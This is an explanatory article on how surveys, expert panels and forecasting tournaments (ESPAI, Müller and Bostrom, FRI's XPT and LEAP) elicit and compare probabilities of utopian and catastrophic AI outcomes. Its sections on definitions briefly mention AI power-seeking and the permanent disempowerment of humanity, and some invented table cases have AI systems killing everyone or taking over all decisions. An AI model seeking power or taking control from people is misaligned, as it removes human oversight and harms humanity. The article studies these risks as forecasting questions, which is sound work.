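# How forecasters elicit and compare the probabilities of utopian and catastrophic AI outcomes

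## What counts as a utopian or a catastrophic AI outcome

Researchers who study the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often ask how likely the technology is to turn out extremely well or extremely badly for humanity. Nobody can calculate this probability from past cases, because no society has yet lived with machines that outdo people at everything. Researchers therefore collect judgments by surveying AI scientists, running forecasting tournaments, convening expert panels and reading the prices on betting markets. Elicitation is the procedure that turns a person's belief into a stated number. The upside tail is the probability a person puts on extremely good outcomes, and the downside tail is the probability they put on extremely bad ones, up to human extinction.

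Three questions follow from these numbers. What probabilities has each method produced for the two extremes? Does anything in the methods, such as their wording or their choice of respondents, raise the estimate for one extreme relative to the other? And what do the answers imply about how fast companies and governments should develop AI? All three depend on what "extremely good" and "extremely bad" mean, and writers on the subject have defined those terms in several ways.

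### Probabilities, conditions and tails

When an AI researcher gives a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, the 5% describes how strongly that researcher believes it will happen. Philosophers call this a subjective probability. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, who developed the idea separately in the 1920s, proposed measuring it with bets. *Probability and Induction* (Psillos and Stergiou, 2024) explains the method using a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true and nothing if it is false. A person's probability for the claim is the highest price at which they would buy the ticket, which is also the lowest price at which they would sell it. Someone who would pay at most 5 cents has a probability of 5%.

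Bets are a poor way to elicit probabilities for either utopian or catastrophic AI outcomes. Nobody can collect winnings after human extinction, and Bostrom (2002) remarked in *Existential Risks* that only a fool would bet on it. If humanity flourished, people could collect, but they might never agree on who had won. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* points out that a bet cannot reveal someone's probability for an event that nobody can verify. Surveys mostly ask people for a number instead.

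Many AI forecasts are also conditional: the forecaster estimates how likely one event is if another occurs. A bet on such a forecast is refunded if the assumed event doesn't occur. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) uses many such conditions in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey of experts, skilled forecasters and the US public. In FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 2% chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2100 if AI progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

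To get the expert's overall probability of catastrophe, forecasters can weight each figure by the probability of its scenario and add the results. If the expert thought slow progress was 70% likely and rapid progress 30% likely, with nothing in between, the overall probability would be 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10%, or 4.4%. Anyone who quoted the 10% without saying that it assumes rapid progress would give a figure more than twice as high.

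High-level machine intelligence, or HLMI, is another common condition. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues define it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* as the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition concerns only what is feasible, so HLMI can exist before employers adopt the machines. In October 2023 the team surveyed 2,778 published AI researchers and asked them to judge HLMI's long-run effect on humanity, assuming that it will exist at some point.

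Other studies also recruit superforecasters, people who were highly accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions. FRI's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes their record as one over short time horizons, so it may be weaker evidence of accuracy on questions that run to 2100.

A "tail" is easiest to see when the forecast is a quantity. Someone who predicts economic growth in 2050 considers a range of values, some more likely than others. That range, with its probabilities, is a distribution, and the tails are its far ends. FRI's report on a later LEAP survey, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, gives an example. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to grow by 5% in 2050, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades. That forecast is in the middle of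 the distribution. The median expert also gave a one-in-ten chance that growth would be at least 10%, which is in the upper tail.

### Why a group's median and mean differ

A survey report has to summarize hundreds of answers in one or two figures, and the choice of figure matters a good deal when the event is unlikely. Suppose five people give the probability of extinction from AI as 1%, 2%, 5%, 7% and 30%. The median, or middle answer, is 5%, and the mean, or total divided by five, is 9%. If the most worried person's answer changes from 30% to 80%, the mean rises to 19% while the median stays at 5%.

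Extreme answers usually pull the mean above the median, because an answer can be 75 points above a median of 5% but at most 5 points below it. In Grace and colleagues' data, the median probability given for extremely bad outcomes of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) was 5% and the mean was 9%.

Both the median and the mean are legitimate summaries. The median shows what a typical respondent thinks, but it doesn't reflect how high the most worried respondents' estimates are. The mean does, but it is also affected by answers from people who misread the question. A median of 5% does not imply that most people answered near 5%. In the same survey, 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or higher.

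### Where to draw the line for catastrophe

FRI defines a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of the world's population within a five-year period. It uses this definition in both LEAP and the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which it held in 2022. With a world population of roughly eight billion, that is more than 800 million deaths. Anyone could use population figures to check whether such a catastrophe had occurred, but humanity might recover from it, as it has from plagues and wars.

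Extinction seems easier to define. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, call the concept fairly crisp and recommend the term "extinction risk" wherever it will do, since everyone understands it. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, notes that humanity will die out eventually, so only premature extinction can count. She adds that the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a disaster if equally intelligent and sentient successors replace it. She therefore refines the definition to the premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life. Survey respondents probably just picture everyone dying.

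People could also survive but lose control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful human influence and of any mechanism for restoring it, and notes that it need not begin with an acute disaster. People disagree about how bad this would be. Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) treats the unintended, permanent disempowerment of nearly all humans as an existential catastrophe, but acknowledges that someone optimistic about the future those AI systems would try to create could disagree. This disagreement affects survey answers because Grace and colleagues asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" in a single phrase. Respondents who expect people to live comfortably under AI rule must decide for themselves whether that is severe enough to include.

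Existential catastrophe is the broadest of these notions. Bostrom's *Existential Risk* (2013) includes two kinds of disaster under the term. In one, intelligent life that began on Earth dies out too early. In the other, it survives but suffers the "permanent and drastic destruction" of its chances of developing well. The philosopher Toby Ord later shortened this to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

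"Potential" is ambiguous, though. Ord considers a simple reading in which it means the value of the best future still open to humanity. Greaves tests that reading by imagining a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and uses advanced technology to stay in power, with about a 1% chance that anyone ever overthrows it. The best future still open is as good as it was before the takeover, so the simple reading implies that humanity has lost no potential, which is plainly wrong.

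Cotton-Barratt and Ord had already proposed a solution to this problem, which was to measure the loss in expected value, the sum of each possible future's value multiplied by its probability. If a free and flourishing future scores 100, and extinction and the permanent dictatorship both score 0, a takeover that cuts the chance of the flourishing future from 80% to 1% lowers expected value from 80 to 1. Nearly all the expected value is lost, even though an escape remains possible.

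These definitions overlap less than their names suggest, as a few invented cases show.

| What happens | More than 10% dead in five years | Human extinction | Existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems kill everyone within a year | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An AI-designed pandemic kills 15% of humanity and the survivors rebuild | Yes | No | No |
| A world dictatorship uses AI surveillance to stay in power for good | No | No | Yes |
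| AI systems gradually and permanently take over all important decisions, and nobody dies | No | No | Disputed |
| Over many generations, flourishing and sentient successors replace humans | No | Yes, taken literally | No |

The choice of line changes the numbers a lot, even when the respondents and the period stay the same. In the XPT the median domain expert put the chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of human extinction at 6%. For the median superforecaster the figures were 9% and 1%. (These cover all causes, AI among them.)

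A smaller FRI project had a similar result. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how 22 people with different views of the danger discussed their disagreements. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. The organisers defined existential catastrophe narrowly, as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They also asked how likely it was that more than 60% of humans would die within some five-year period before 2100. The concerned group's median was 32%, and the sceptics' was 1%, about eight times their first answer.

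### Where to draw the line for utopia

Utopian outcomes have no measure equivalent to the death count used for catastrophic ones. Grace and colleagues gave respondents the category "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and let each decide how rapid the growth must be and what counts as flourishing.

Some writers describe scenarios instead. *Five Worlds of AI*, by Aaronson and Barak, sketches several without assigning them probabilities. In one, "Singularia", superhuman AI systems treat people as benevolent gods might and give them unlimited material abundance. This scenario is hard for a forecaster to classify because the humans are rich and safe but do not appear to be in charge. A respondent who cares a great deal about human control could count it as permanent disempowerment, and therefore as a catastrophe, while another counts it as a utopia.

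FRI asked its panel about more measurable outcomes, namely health, income and satisfaction with life. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects US life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100, compared with 85 if progress is slow and 79 today. These forecasts can eventually be checked, but they leave open how much improvement would count as extremely good. One measure can also improve a lot while another barely changes. On a ladder from 0 to 10, people around the world rated their lives at 5.44 on average in 2025, and most of the panel's median forecasts for 2040 rise only to about 5.5 or 5.6, however fast AI advances. Whether a world with much longer lives and faster growth but hardly any more contentment is a utopia depends on what one wants from a utopia.

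Cotton-Barratt and Ord tried to define a direct counterpart to existential catastrophe. They called it an existential eucatastrophe, an event after which the future has much more expected value than before. "Eucatastrophe" is J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. They call the chance of an existential eucatastrophe "existential hope". Their historical example is the origin of life, and Greaves lists friendly advanced AI among possible future examples.

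The 2025 "Better Futures" essays from Forethought, a research organisation, use a more demanding standard. They separate surviving, which means avoiding a catastrophe, from flourishing, which is how good the future is if humanity survives. They measure flourishing against a near-best future, so even a peaceful and wealthy world might fall far short.

A forecaster who gives only a probability of extinction leaves out how good the world would be if humanity survived. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 90% chance of surviving, and that a surviving world would achieve a tenth of the value it could have had. If catastrophe counts as zero, the expected value is 0.9 × 0.1, or 9% of the best possible. Making survival certain would raise this to 10%, while doubling the quality of the surviving world would raise it to 18%.

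### Why the two ends are not mirror images

People with opposite politics would agree on whether a future involves extinction, but flourishing is a matter of degree, and people disagree about how much a society is flourishing. Aaronson and Barak observe that some people could regard a future as good while others regard it as a dystopia, much as people now argue over whether modern civilisation is a story of escape from poverty or of persistent inequality.

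Also, a forecaster can attach a date to a catastrophe but not to the failure to reach a wonderful future, because that failure consists of something never happening. In Greaves's example, founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would be an event, but humanity never founding one would not. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that a missed eucatastrophe is itself a catastrophe under Bostrom's definition, which compares humanity with the most it could achieve. Few survey respondents are likely to read "extremely bad" as including a missed eucatastrophe.

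Even the expected-value definitions, which look symmetrical, can treat a development's success and failure differently depending on how likely it is. Greaves shows this with a simple model in which S is some very good development. To put numbers on her argument, suppose the future is worth 100 if S occurs, 10 if it does not, and 0 if humanity goes extinct. If S has a 40% chance, the future's expected value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10, or 46. S occurring would add 54, more than doubling that value, and S failing to occur would remove 36, or 78% of it. So S is a eucatastrophe and its failure is a catastrophe. If S instead has a 95% chance, the expected value is already 95.5. S occurring would add only 4.5, while its failure would remove 85.5, about nine-tenths of the total. The failure is still a catastrophe, but S is no longer a eucatastrophe because it is roughly what everyone expected. Someone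 already confident that AI will go well can therefore see much to lose and little to gain relative to their current expectations, while a pessimist who thinks S very unlikely sees the reverse.

It is therefore risky to say how many times likelier utopia is than doom, because the same forecasts can give very different ratios depending on how each outcome is defined. In LEAP's figures for rapid AI progress, the median expert puts the chance of an AI-related global catastrophe by 2050 at 5%. If "very good" means growth of at least 5% in advanced economies in 2050, which is the experts' central forecast, the good outcome has a chance of about one in two and is ten times as likely as the catastrophe. If it means growth of at least 10%, the chance is one in ten and the ratio falls to two to one. Raising the threshold for catastrophe from the death of a tenth of humanity to extinction would increase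 the ratio again, since extinction is less likely.

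## Surveys that ask AI researchers to divide probability from extremely good to extremely bad

In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, each researcher divided 100% among five categories of outcome, from extremely good to extremely bad. The answers therefore show the probabilities each person gave to both extremes under the same assumptions. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 5%. At least five surveys with published results have used some version of this question, the first in 2012–13 and the latest in October 2023.

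### How the question works

*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), a results page from AI Impacts, the research group that runs the survey, gives the full wording of the question. Respondents read the definition of HLMI (machines that outdo human workers at every task) and assume that it will exist one day. They then judge how positive or negative "the overall impact of this" will be for humanity "in the long run" by assigning five categories probabilities that must add to 100%. The best category is "extremely good", with rapid growth in human flourishing as its example, and the worst is "extremely bad", with human extinction as its example. The three categories in between cover outcomes that are good on balance, roughly neutral, or bad on balance.

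The question assumes that HLMI will exist at some point, so researchers who doubt this have to answer as if it will. The question also leaves out harm from weaker systems. For example, deaths from a pandemic that terrorists designed with the help of a weaker AI system would not count as an effect of HLMI.

The question has no deadline and concerns the overall effect, so a person who expects thirty years of mass unemployment followed by centuries of prosperity could reasonably call that future extremely good. The answers are therefore hard to compare with forecasts that stop at a fixed date, such as the XPT's estimates for 2100.

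The five probabilities must total 100%, but this links the two extremes only loosely. A respondent can add ten points to "extremely good" without lowering "extremely bad" by taking them from the three middle categories. One respondent can give 40% to each extreme and another can give 1% to each.

### The first version, in 2012–13

The philosophers Müller and Bostrom ran what seems to be the earliest of these surveys, questioning four groups of specialists between November 2012 and mid-2013, and reported it in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a lower bar than later surveys set. They gave no example of an extremely good outcome and labelled the worst category "existential catastrophe". The online form added up each person's percentages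 and showed the total in red unless it came to 100%.

Müller and Bostrom invited 549 people to take their survey, and 170 (31%) answered. Their paper gives means but no medians for this question, so its figures are not directly comparable with the medians from later surveys.

| Group (number of answers) | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
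| Attendees of a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI (43) | 17% | 24% | 23% | 17% | 18% |
| Attendees of conferences on artificial general intelligence (72) | 28% | 25% | 12% | 12% | 24% |
| Members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (26) | 31% | 30% | 20% | 13% | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors (29) | 20% | 40% | 19% | 13% | 8% |
| Everyone (170) | 24% | 28% | 17% | 13% | 18% |

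In the bottom row, the full sample gives 24% to extremely good and 18% to extremely bad. But two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended conferences that one or both authors had organised or hosted, and those people were far more worried than the rest. Pooling the Greek researchers with the most cited authors, in proportion to their numbers, gives about 25% for extremely good and 7% for extremely bad. That makes extremely good between three and four times as likely as extremely bad, compared with 1.3 times in the full sample. The pooled figures are rough because they are based on only 55 answers, but they show how much the overall result depended on whom the authors invited.

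People at the conferences on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities like a human's, gave more than half their probability to the two extremes together, while the most cited authors gave 28%. The conference group expected HLMI to change a great deal, for better or worse. Calling them simply pessimists would be misleading, since the 28% they gave to an extremely good outcome was also above the overall mean.

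### Four surveys of machine-learning researchers

In 2016, Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her collaborators adapted the question for the first Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the survey, for which they invited every author from the 2015 meetings of two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. They changed the definition of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to require machines to perform every task rather than most professions. They also added an example to the best category and made human extinction the example for the worst. A permanent dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe but leave people alive, so the new wording may have led some respondents to consider a narrower set of disasters, although "e.g." still allowed them to include others.

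ESPAI's organisers try not to select participants by their views about the future. They take names from the author lists of major conferences, and their invitations describe the topic broadly, without mentioning AI risk. They also pay respondents. In 2023 they first offered $50 to one random group and nothing to another. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so they then offered it to everyone. The questionnaire is long, so each person gets a random selection of its questions, but in 2023 everyone got the five-step outcome question and could not skip it.

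Between the first two rounds of ESPAI, a partly overlapping team ran its own survey in late 2019 and early 2020. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) kept the five categories but gave most respondents a different definition of HLMI, under which machines collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median worker paid to do them. The team also resurveyed the 2016 respondents using the old definition. The two groups did not differ significantly in their overall outlook, so the team combined their 373 answers to this question. AI Impacts warns, however, that the rewording makes much of the 2019 data hard to compare directly with ESPAI's.

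The next table gives the median for each category in all four surveys.

| Survey | Responses | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | 20% | 25% | 20% | 10% | 5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | 524 of 2,652 (20%), plus 84 of the 352 from 2016 | 20% | 27% | 16% | 10% | 2% |
| ESPAI 2022 | 738 of about 4,271 (17%) | 10% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 5% |
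| ESPAI 2023 | 2,778 of 18,459 (15%) | 10% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 5% |

At least 79% of the people contacted for each of these main samples did not respond, so the results could be biased if nonrespondents' opinions differed from respondents'.

### The 2023 result in full

The 2023 survey drew on six publication venues instead of two, and 2,704 people answered its question about five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely bad. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that, in that order, the median probabilities were 10%, 25%, 20%, 15% and 5%, and the means were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%.

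The means add to 100%, as each person's answers do, but the medians add to only 75% because the middle answer for each category can come from a different person. The five medians therefore do not describe any one respondent's view.

The median probability was 10% for an extremely good outcome and 5% for an extremely bad one, a ratio of two to one. The means were 23% and 9%, a ratio of about 2.6 to one. A minority of respondents gave high probabilities for each outcome, and their answers raised the mean more for extremely good outcomes, where it was 13 points above the median, than for extremely bad ones, where it was 4 points above.

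In 2022 the medians were also 10% for extremely good and 5% for extremely bad, but the means were 24% and 14%. The ratio of medians was therefore 2 in both years, while the ratio of means rose from about 1.7 in 2022 to 2.6 in 2023, almost entirely because the mean for extremely bad fell.

A ratio is also very sensitive to changes in a small denominator. The median probability of an extremely good outcome was 20% in both 2016 and 2019, but the median for extremely bad fell from 5% to 2%. That three-percentage-point drop raised the ratio of good to bad from four to ten.

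Because extinction was given only as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome, it is not entirely clear what respondents included in that category. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) explains that the organisers added direct questions about extinction and permanent disempowerment in 2022 to find out. The medians were again 5% or 10%, but in 2023 the means for such questions were well above the 9% mean for "extremely bad" outcomes.

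### Did researchers become less optimistic?

The median for extremely good fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and stayed there in 2023, while the median for extremely bad was 5% in all three years. These figures don't clearly show that researchers became less hopeful about an extremely good outcome while remaining equally worried about an extremely bad one, because no category had a higher median in 2022 than in 2016. The sum of the five medians fell from 80% to 60%, even though each respondent still had 100% to distribute.

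The median probability for every category can fall when people become more confident in different outcomes. Suppose three people divide their probability among good, neutral and bad outcomes, and all of them answer 40%, 30% and 30%. The medians are the same three numbers, which add to 100%. Now suppose one person puts 90% on good, another 90% on neutral and the third 90% on bad, and each splits the remaining 10% evenly. The median for every category is now 5%, and the three medians add to 15%.

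According to AI Impacts, the share of surveyed AI researchers who gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 50% rose from 3% in 2016 to 9% in 2022. A quarter of the 2022 respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of zero.

The means are better evidence of a decline in optimism, though they start only in 2019. For that year, Zhang and colleagues reported means of 18% for neutral, 16% for on balance bad and 7% for extremely bad, which leaves 59% for the two good categories together. Those two categories totaled 50% in 2022 and 52% in 2023. Grace and colleagues concluded that researchers had become "somewhat less optimistic" between 2016 and 2022. That seems right, but the change was probably smaller than the halving of the median suggests, and the different definition of HLMI in 2019 might account for part of it.

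The mean probability given to extremely bad outcomes has varied more than the steady median of 5%. It was 7% in 2019, 14% in 2022 and 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance fell from 48% in 2022 to 38% in 2023. The four venues added in 2023 do not seem to explain the fall, since respondents from the two original conferences had very similar opinions to the full sample. The 2023 median was exactly 5% in industry and in academia, among people who had studied in Asia and in North America, and among those who had thought a lot or a little about the subject. Many people probably chose 5% because it is a round number, in which case opinion could shift considerably on either side of it without changing the median. The median for extremely good outcomes varied more, from 10% to 15% across the same groups.

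Zhang and colleagues combined the five probabilities into a single score. They counted extremely good as 2, on balance good as 1, neutral as 0, on balance bad as −1 and extremely bad as −2, then weighted each value by its probability. The score was 0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019, a difference that was not statistically significant. The same calculation with ESPAI's means gives about 0.3 for 2022 and 0.4 for 2023. The comparison is rough because these figures use means, while the team describes its 0.59 as a median in one place.

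The score also depends on the strong assumption that extinction is only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance, and exactly as bad as rapid flourishing is good. Someone who thinks extinction is much worse would reach a different verdict from the same probabilities. With the 2023 means, the score turns negative if the extremely bad outcome is weighted at about −6.4 or lower.

The newest of these figures date from 2023. AI Impacts ran another ESPAI in 2024 but had not published the results by mid-2026. Researchers' expectations can change quickly. Grace and colleagues report that in 2022 respondents as a group gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2060, and about fourteen months later a similar group gave it a 50% chance by 2047. Researchers' views of the two extremes may have changed just as much since October 2023, so it would be a mistake to quote 10% and 5% as their current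 views.

### Optimists who expect danger, and pessimists who see great promise

Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, and that many of those who gave high probabilities to bad outcomes also gave high probabilities to good ones. This overlap can be seen only in individual answers, because averages combine them.

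Of the respondents, 68% were net optimists, meaning that they gave the two good categories a higher total probability than the two bad ones. Yet 48% of the net optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, and 59% of net pessimists gave extremely good outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Net optimists made up 68% of respondents, and 48% of them saw at least a 5% chance of something as bad as human extinction, so about a third of all respondents were both optimistic and worried. Since 58% of all respondents gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, more than half of these worried researchers were net optimists. A journalist could truthfully report that two-thirds of AI researchers expect more good than harm, or that most of them see a serious risk of disaster. Many researchers hold both views, though readers might take the two reports to describe rival camps.

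Two invented respondents show why sorting people into optimists and pessimists can mislead.

| | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 45% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Ben | 3% | 27% | 30% | 38% | 2% |

Ana puts 60% on good outcomes and 30% on bad ones, which makes her a net optimist. Ben, at 30% and 40%, is a net pessimist. But Ana gives an extremely bad outcome ten times the probability that Ben does. Ben expects HLMI to be a disappointment, perhaps through lost jobs and worse politics, and sees little chance of either extinction or utopia.

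Ana and Ben differ mainly in how much they expect HLMI to change the world. Real respondents do too. In the 2023 survey, women generally expected less extreme outcomes than men, both good and bad, so it would be hard to call either group more optimistic.

Simple labels fit some respondents. In 2019, 11% put all their probability on the two good categories, which Zhang and colleagues thought might indicate overconfidence. For most of the others, a label leaves out the probabilities that matter for policy. Ana has more reason than Ben to want safety precautions because she thinks disaster is more likely, but she also has more to lose if those precautions prevent or greatly delay an extremely good outcome.

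## Forecasting tournaments on AI catastrophe

Surveys such as Grace and colleagues' collect each person's answers once. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022, 169 people worked on their forecasts for up to four months, wrote out their reasons and competed for prizes by persuading one another. FRI also replaced the surveys' loose category "extremely bad" with two defined events, global catastrophe and extinction, and gave them dates. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-caused global catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13% and of AI-caused extinction at 0.38%, while the median AI expert gave 12% and 3%.

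### How the tournament worked

Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the XPT, described its design in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). To find experts, the organisers wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks and asked their contacts to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Research assistants then judged which applicants were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change. Karger calls the result a convenience sample because it consists of experts who were willing to spend four months forecasting. The organisers approached superforecasters personally and through an online forum for superforecasters.

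The forecasting had four stages:

1. Each participant made forecasts alone, before seeing anyone else's.
2. Superforecasters joined teams of superforecasters, and experts joined teams of experts from all the fields. They discussed the questions and revised their forecasts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts argued with each other and revised again.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members could change their own a last time.

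Participants explained their forecasts at every stage, writing more than five million words in total. Everyone had to answer the questions on catastrophe and extinction for 2030, 2050 and 2100. Each person also received a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions, such as how much the largest AI training run would cost.

FRI awarded some of the prize money to forecasters whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful. It set aside more money for accuracy bonuses in 2024 and 2030, when the answers to shorter-run questions would be known.

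### Paying for forecasts that nobody can check

The accuracy bonuses relied on a proper scoring rule, a formula under which people do best on average by stating the probability they believe. The Brier score, a well-known example, penalises a forecaster by the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who believes an event has a 20% chance and says so has an expected penalty of 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2², or 0.16. Saying 50% would raise it to 0.25, and saying 0% would raise it to 0.20.

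Paying forecasters for accuracy doesn't work for questions about 2100, because few people will think harder now for $10 then. Even if FRI could pay at once, a Brier score would give forecasters little reason to report very small probabilities accurately. Someone who believes 1% but writes 0.1% increases their expected penalty by only 0.000081. Before the XPT, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had argued in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, partly because feedback on accuracy comes slowly.

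FRI's substitute was reciprocal scoring. For each long-run question, participants gave their own probability and then predicted what the superforecasters and the experts would say. FRI scored those predictions against the two groups' actual answers. The idea is that predicting the forecast of a skilled group that is trying to be accurate requires thinking through the same evidence.

Karger and his collaborators tested the method on 1,500 members of the public, using questions that would soon have answers. A third of them gave their opinions, a third earned money for accuracy, and a third earned money for predicting what superforecasters would say. The two paid groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the unpaid group.

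Reciprocal scoring can reward inaccurate forecasts when the group whose answers participants predict shares a bias. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of some disaster, but superforecasters all say 1% because they are used to questions on which little changes from year to year. A participant who reads the evidence correctly and knows how superforecasters think will win the prize by predicting 1%, and would miss it by predicting the more accurate 5%. If the group overestimated the risk instead, the scoring would reward people for predicting that overestimate. Karger acknowledges that the method depends on the choice of group. For example, people asked to predict a random New Yorker's answer to a hard question might say 50%.

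This makes one of the XPT's results hard to interpret. Hadshar, writing with FRI, reports that the people who best predicted others' answers also tended to give lower probabilities of disaster. Among AI experts, the top fifth, only five people, gave a median of 3% for catastrophe and 0.24% for extinction, compared with 12% and 3% for all AI experts. Superforecasters also scored better than experts overall, but only because they were better at predicting one another; the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together, so their high scores may reflect familiarity with one another more than insight into AI.

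FRI did not pay people directly for the 2100 forecasts it publishes. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the main XPT report mostly uses participants' own probabilities, which carried no reward, although Hadshar describes the tournament's long-run forecasts as incentivised. Reciprocal scoring may have made people think harder about their own forecasts, but it gave them no financial reason to move those forecasts towards the group's.

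### The forecasts for 2100

The table gives the median forecasts that Hadshar reports. A global catastrophe again means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The extinction question also counted a fall in world population to below 5,000 as extinction.

| Event caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
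| Global catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' medians come from about 30 people. Their median probability of extinction by 2100 is eight times the superforecasters', and their median probability of catastrophe is between five and six times as high. In percentage points, the groups differ more on catastrophe (almost 10 points) than on extinction (fewer than 3). Karger points out that the ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability by a cost, while the absolute level matters more to someone who wants to keep the risk below a fixed limit, such as 5%.

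The AI experts' higher figures do not seem to reflect a general tendency among experts to give high estimates. Experts and superforecasters gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, about 0.004%. That is also the risk with the best historical data.

Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100, nearly twice the chance they gave AI, but they considered AI about five times as likely to cause extinction. Dividing the median for extinction by the median for catastrophe suggests that they expected roughly 18% of AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with 2% of nuclear ones. These percentages are rough because the two medians can come from different people. Such small probabilities also depend on how the question is asked, and members of the public gave far lower ones after FRI showed them how likely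 some other rare events are.

Some of the disagreement was about whether AI will become powerful enough to be dangerous. After the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour, arrives by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median had been about nine times the superforecasters' and was now six times as high, so most of the disagreement remained when both groups assumed the same technology. The comparison is inexact because FRI didn't specify in the follow-up question that AI had to cause the extinction.

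Even so, both groups gave AI the largest share when FRI asked them to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to reduce existential risks.

### Why months of debate changed few minds

Morris, also writing with FRI, says the organisers had expected discussion to bring the forecasts together, but it mostly did not. The AI experts' median for extinction by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, while the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' median was still about eight times as high. Karger is reluctant to attribute even this change to persuasion. AI safety was getting more attention at the time, which could have reassured the experts, and more experts than superforecasters dropped out during the tournament.

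The format probably made persuasion harder. Participants argued in writing on an online platform, across dozens of questions, with no scheduled calls and little guidance. Karger recalls exchanges in which an expert cited Toby Ord's published estimates and a superforecaster replied that these were only one philosopher's opinion. Those discussions made no progress, but Karger also saw people change a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had missed.

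The definition of extinction, fewer than 5,000 people left alive, also affected the argument. According to Hadshar, doubters argued that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI system would have little reason to make the great effort needed to kill them. Worried participants listed possible weapons, including engineered pathogens and attacks on supply chains, and added that AI might need to succeed only once. The remote communities are a good reason to doubt that so few people would survive, but hardly a reason to doubt that humanity could permanently lose control of its future, which the XPT did not ask about.

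Morris notes that the two groups made similar forecasts on many short-run questions while disagreeing strongly about the long-run risk. If 2030 turns out as both groups expect, that won't show which group is right about 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

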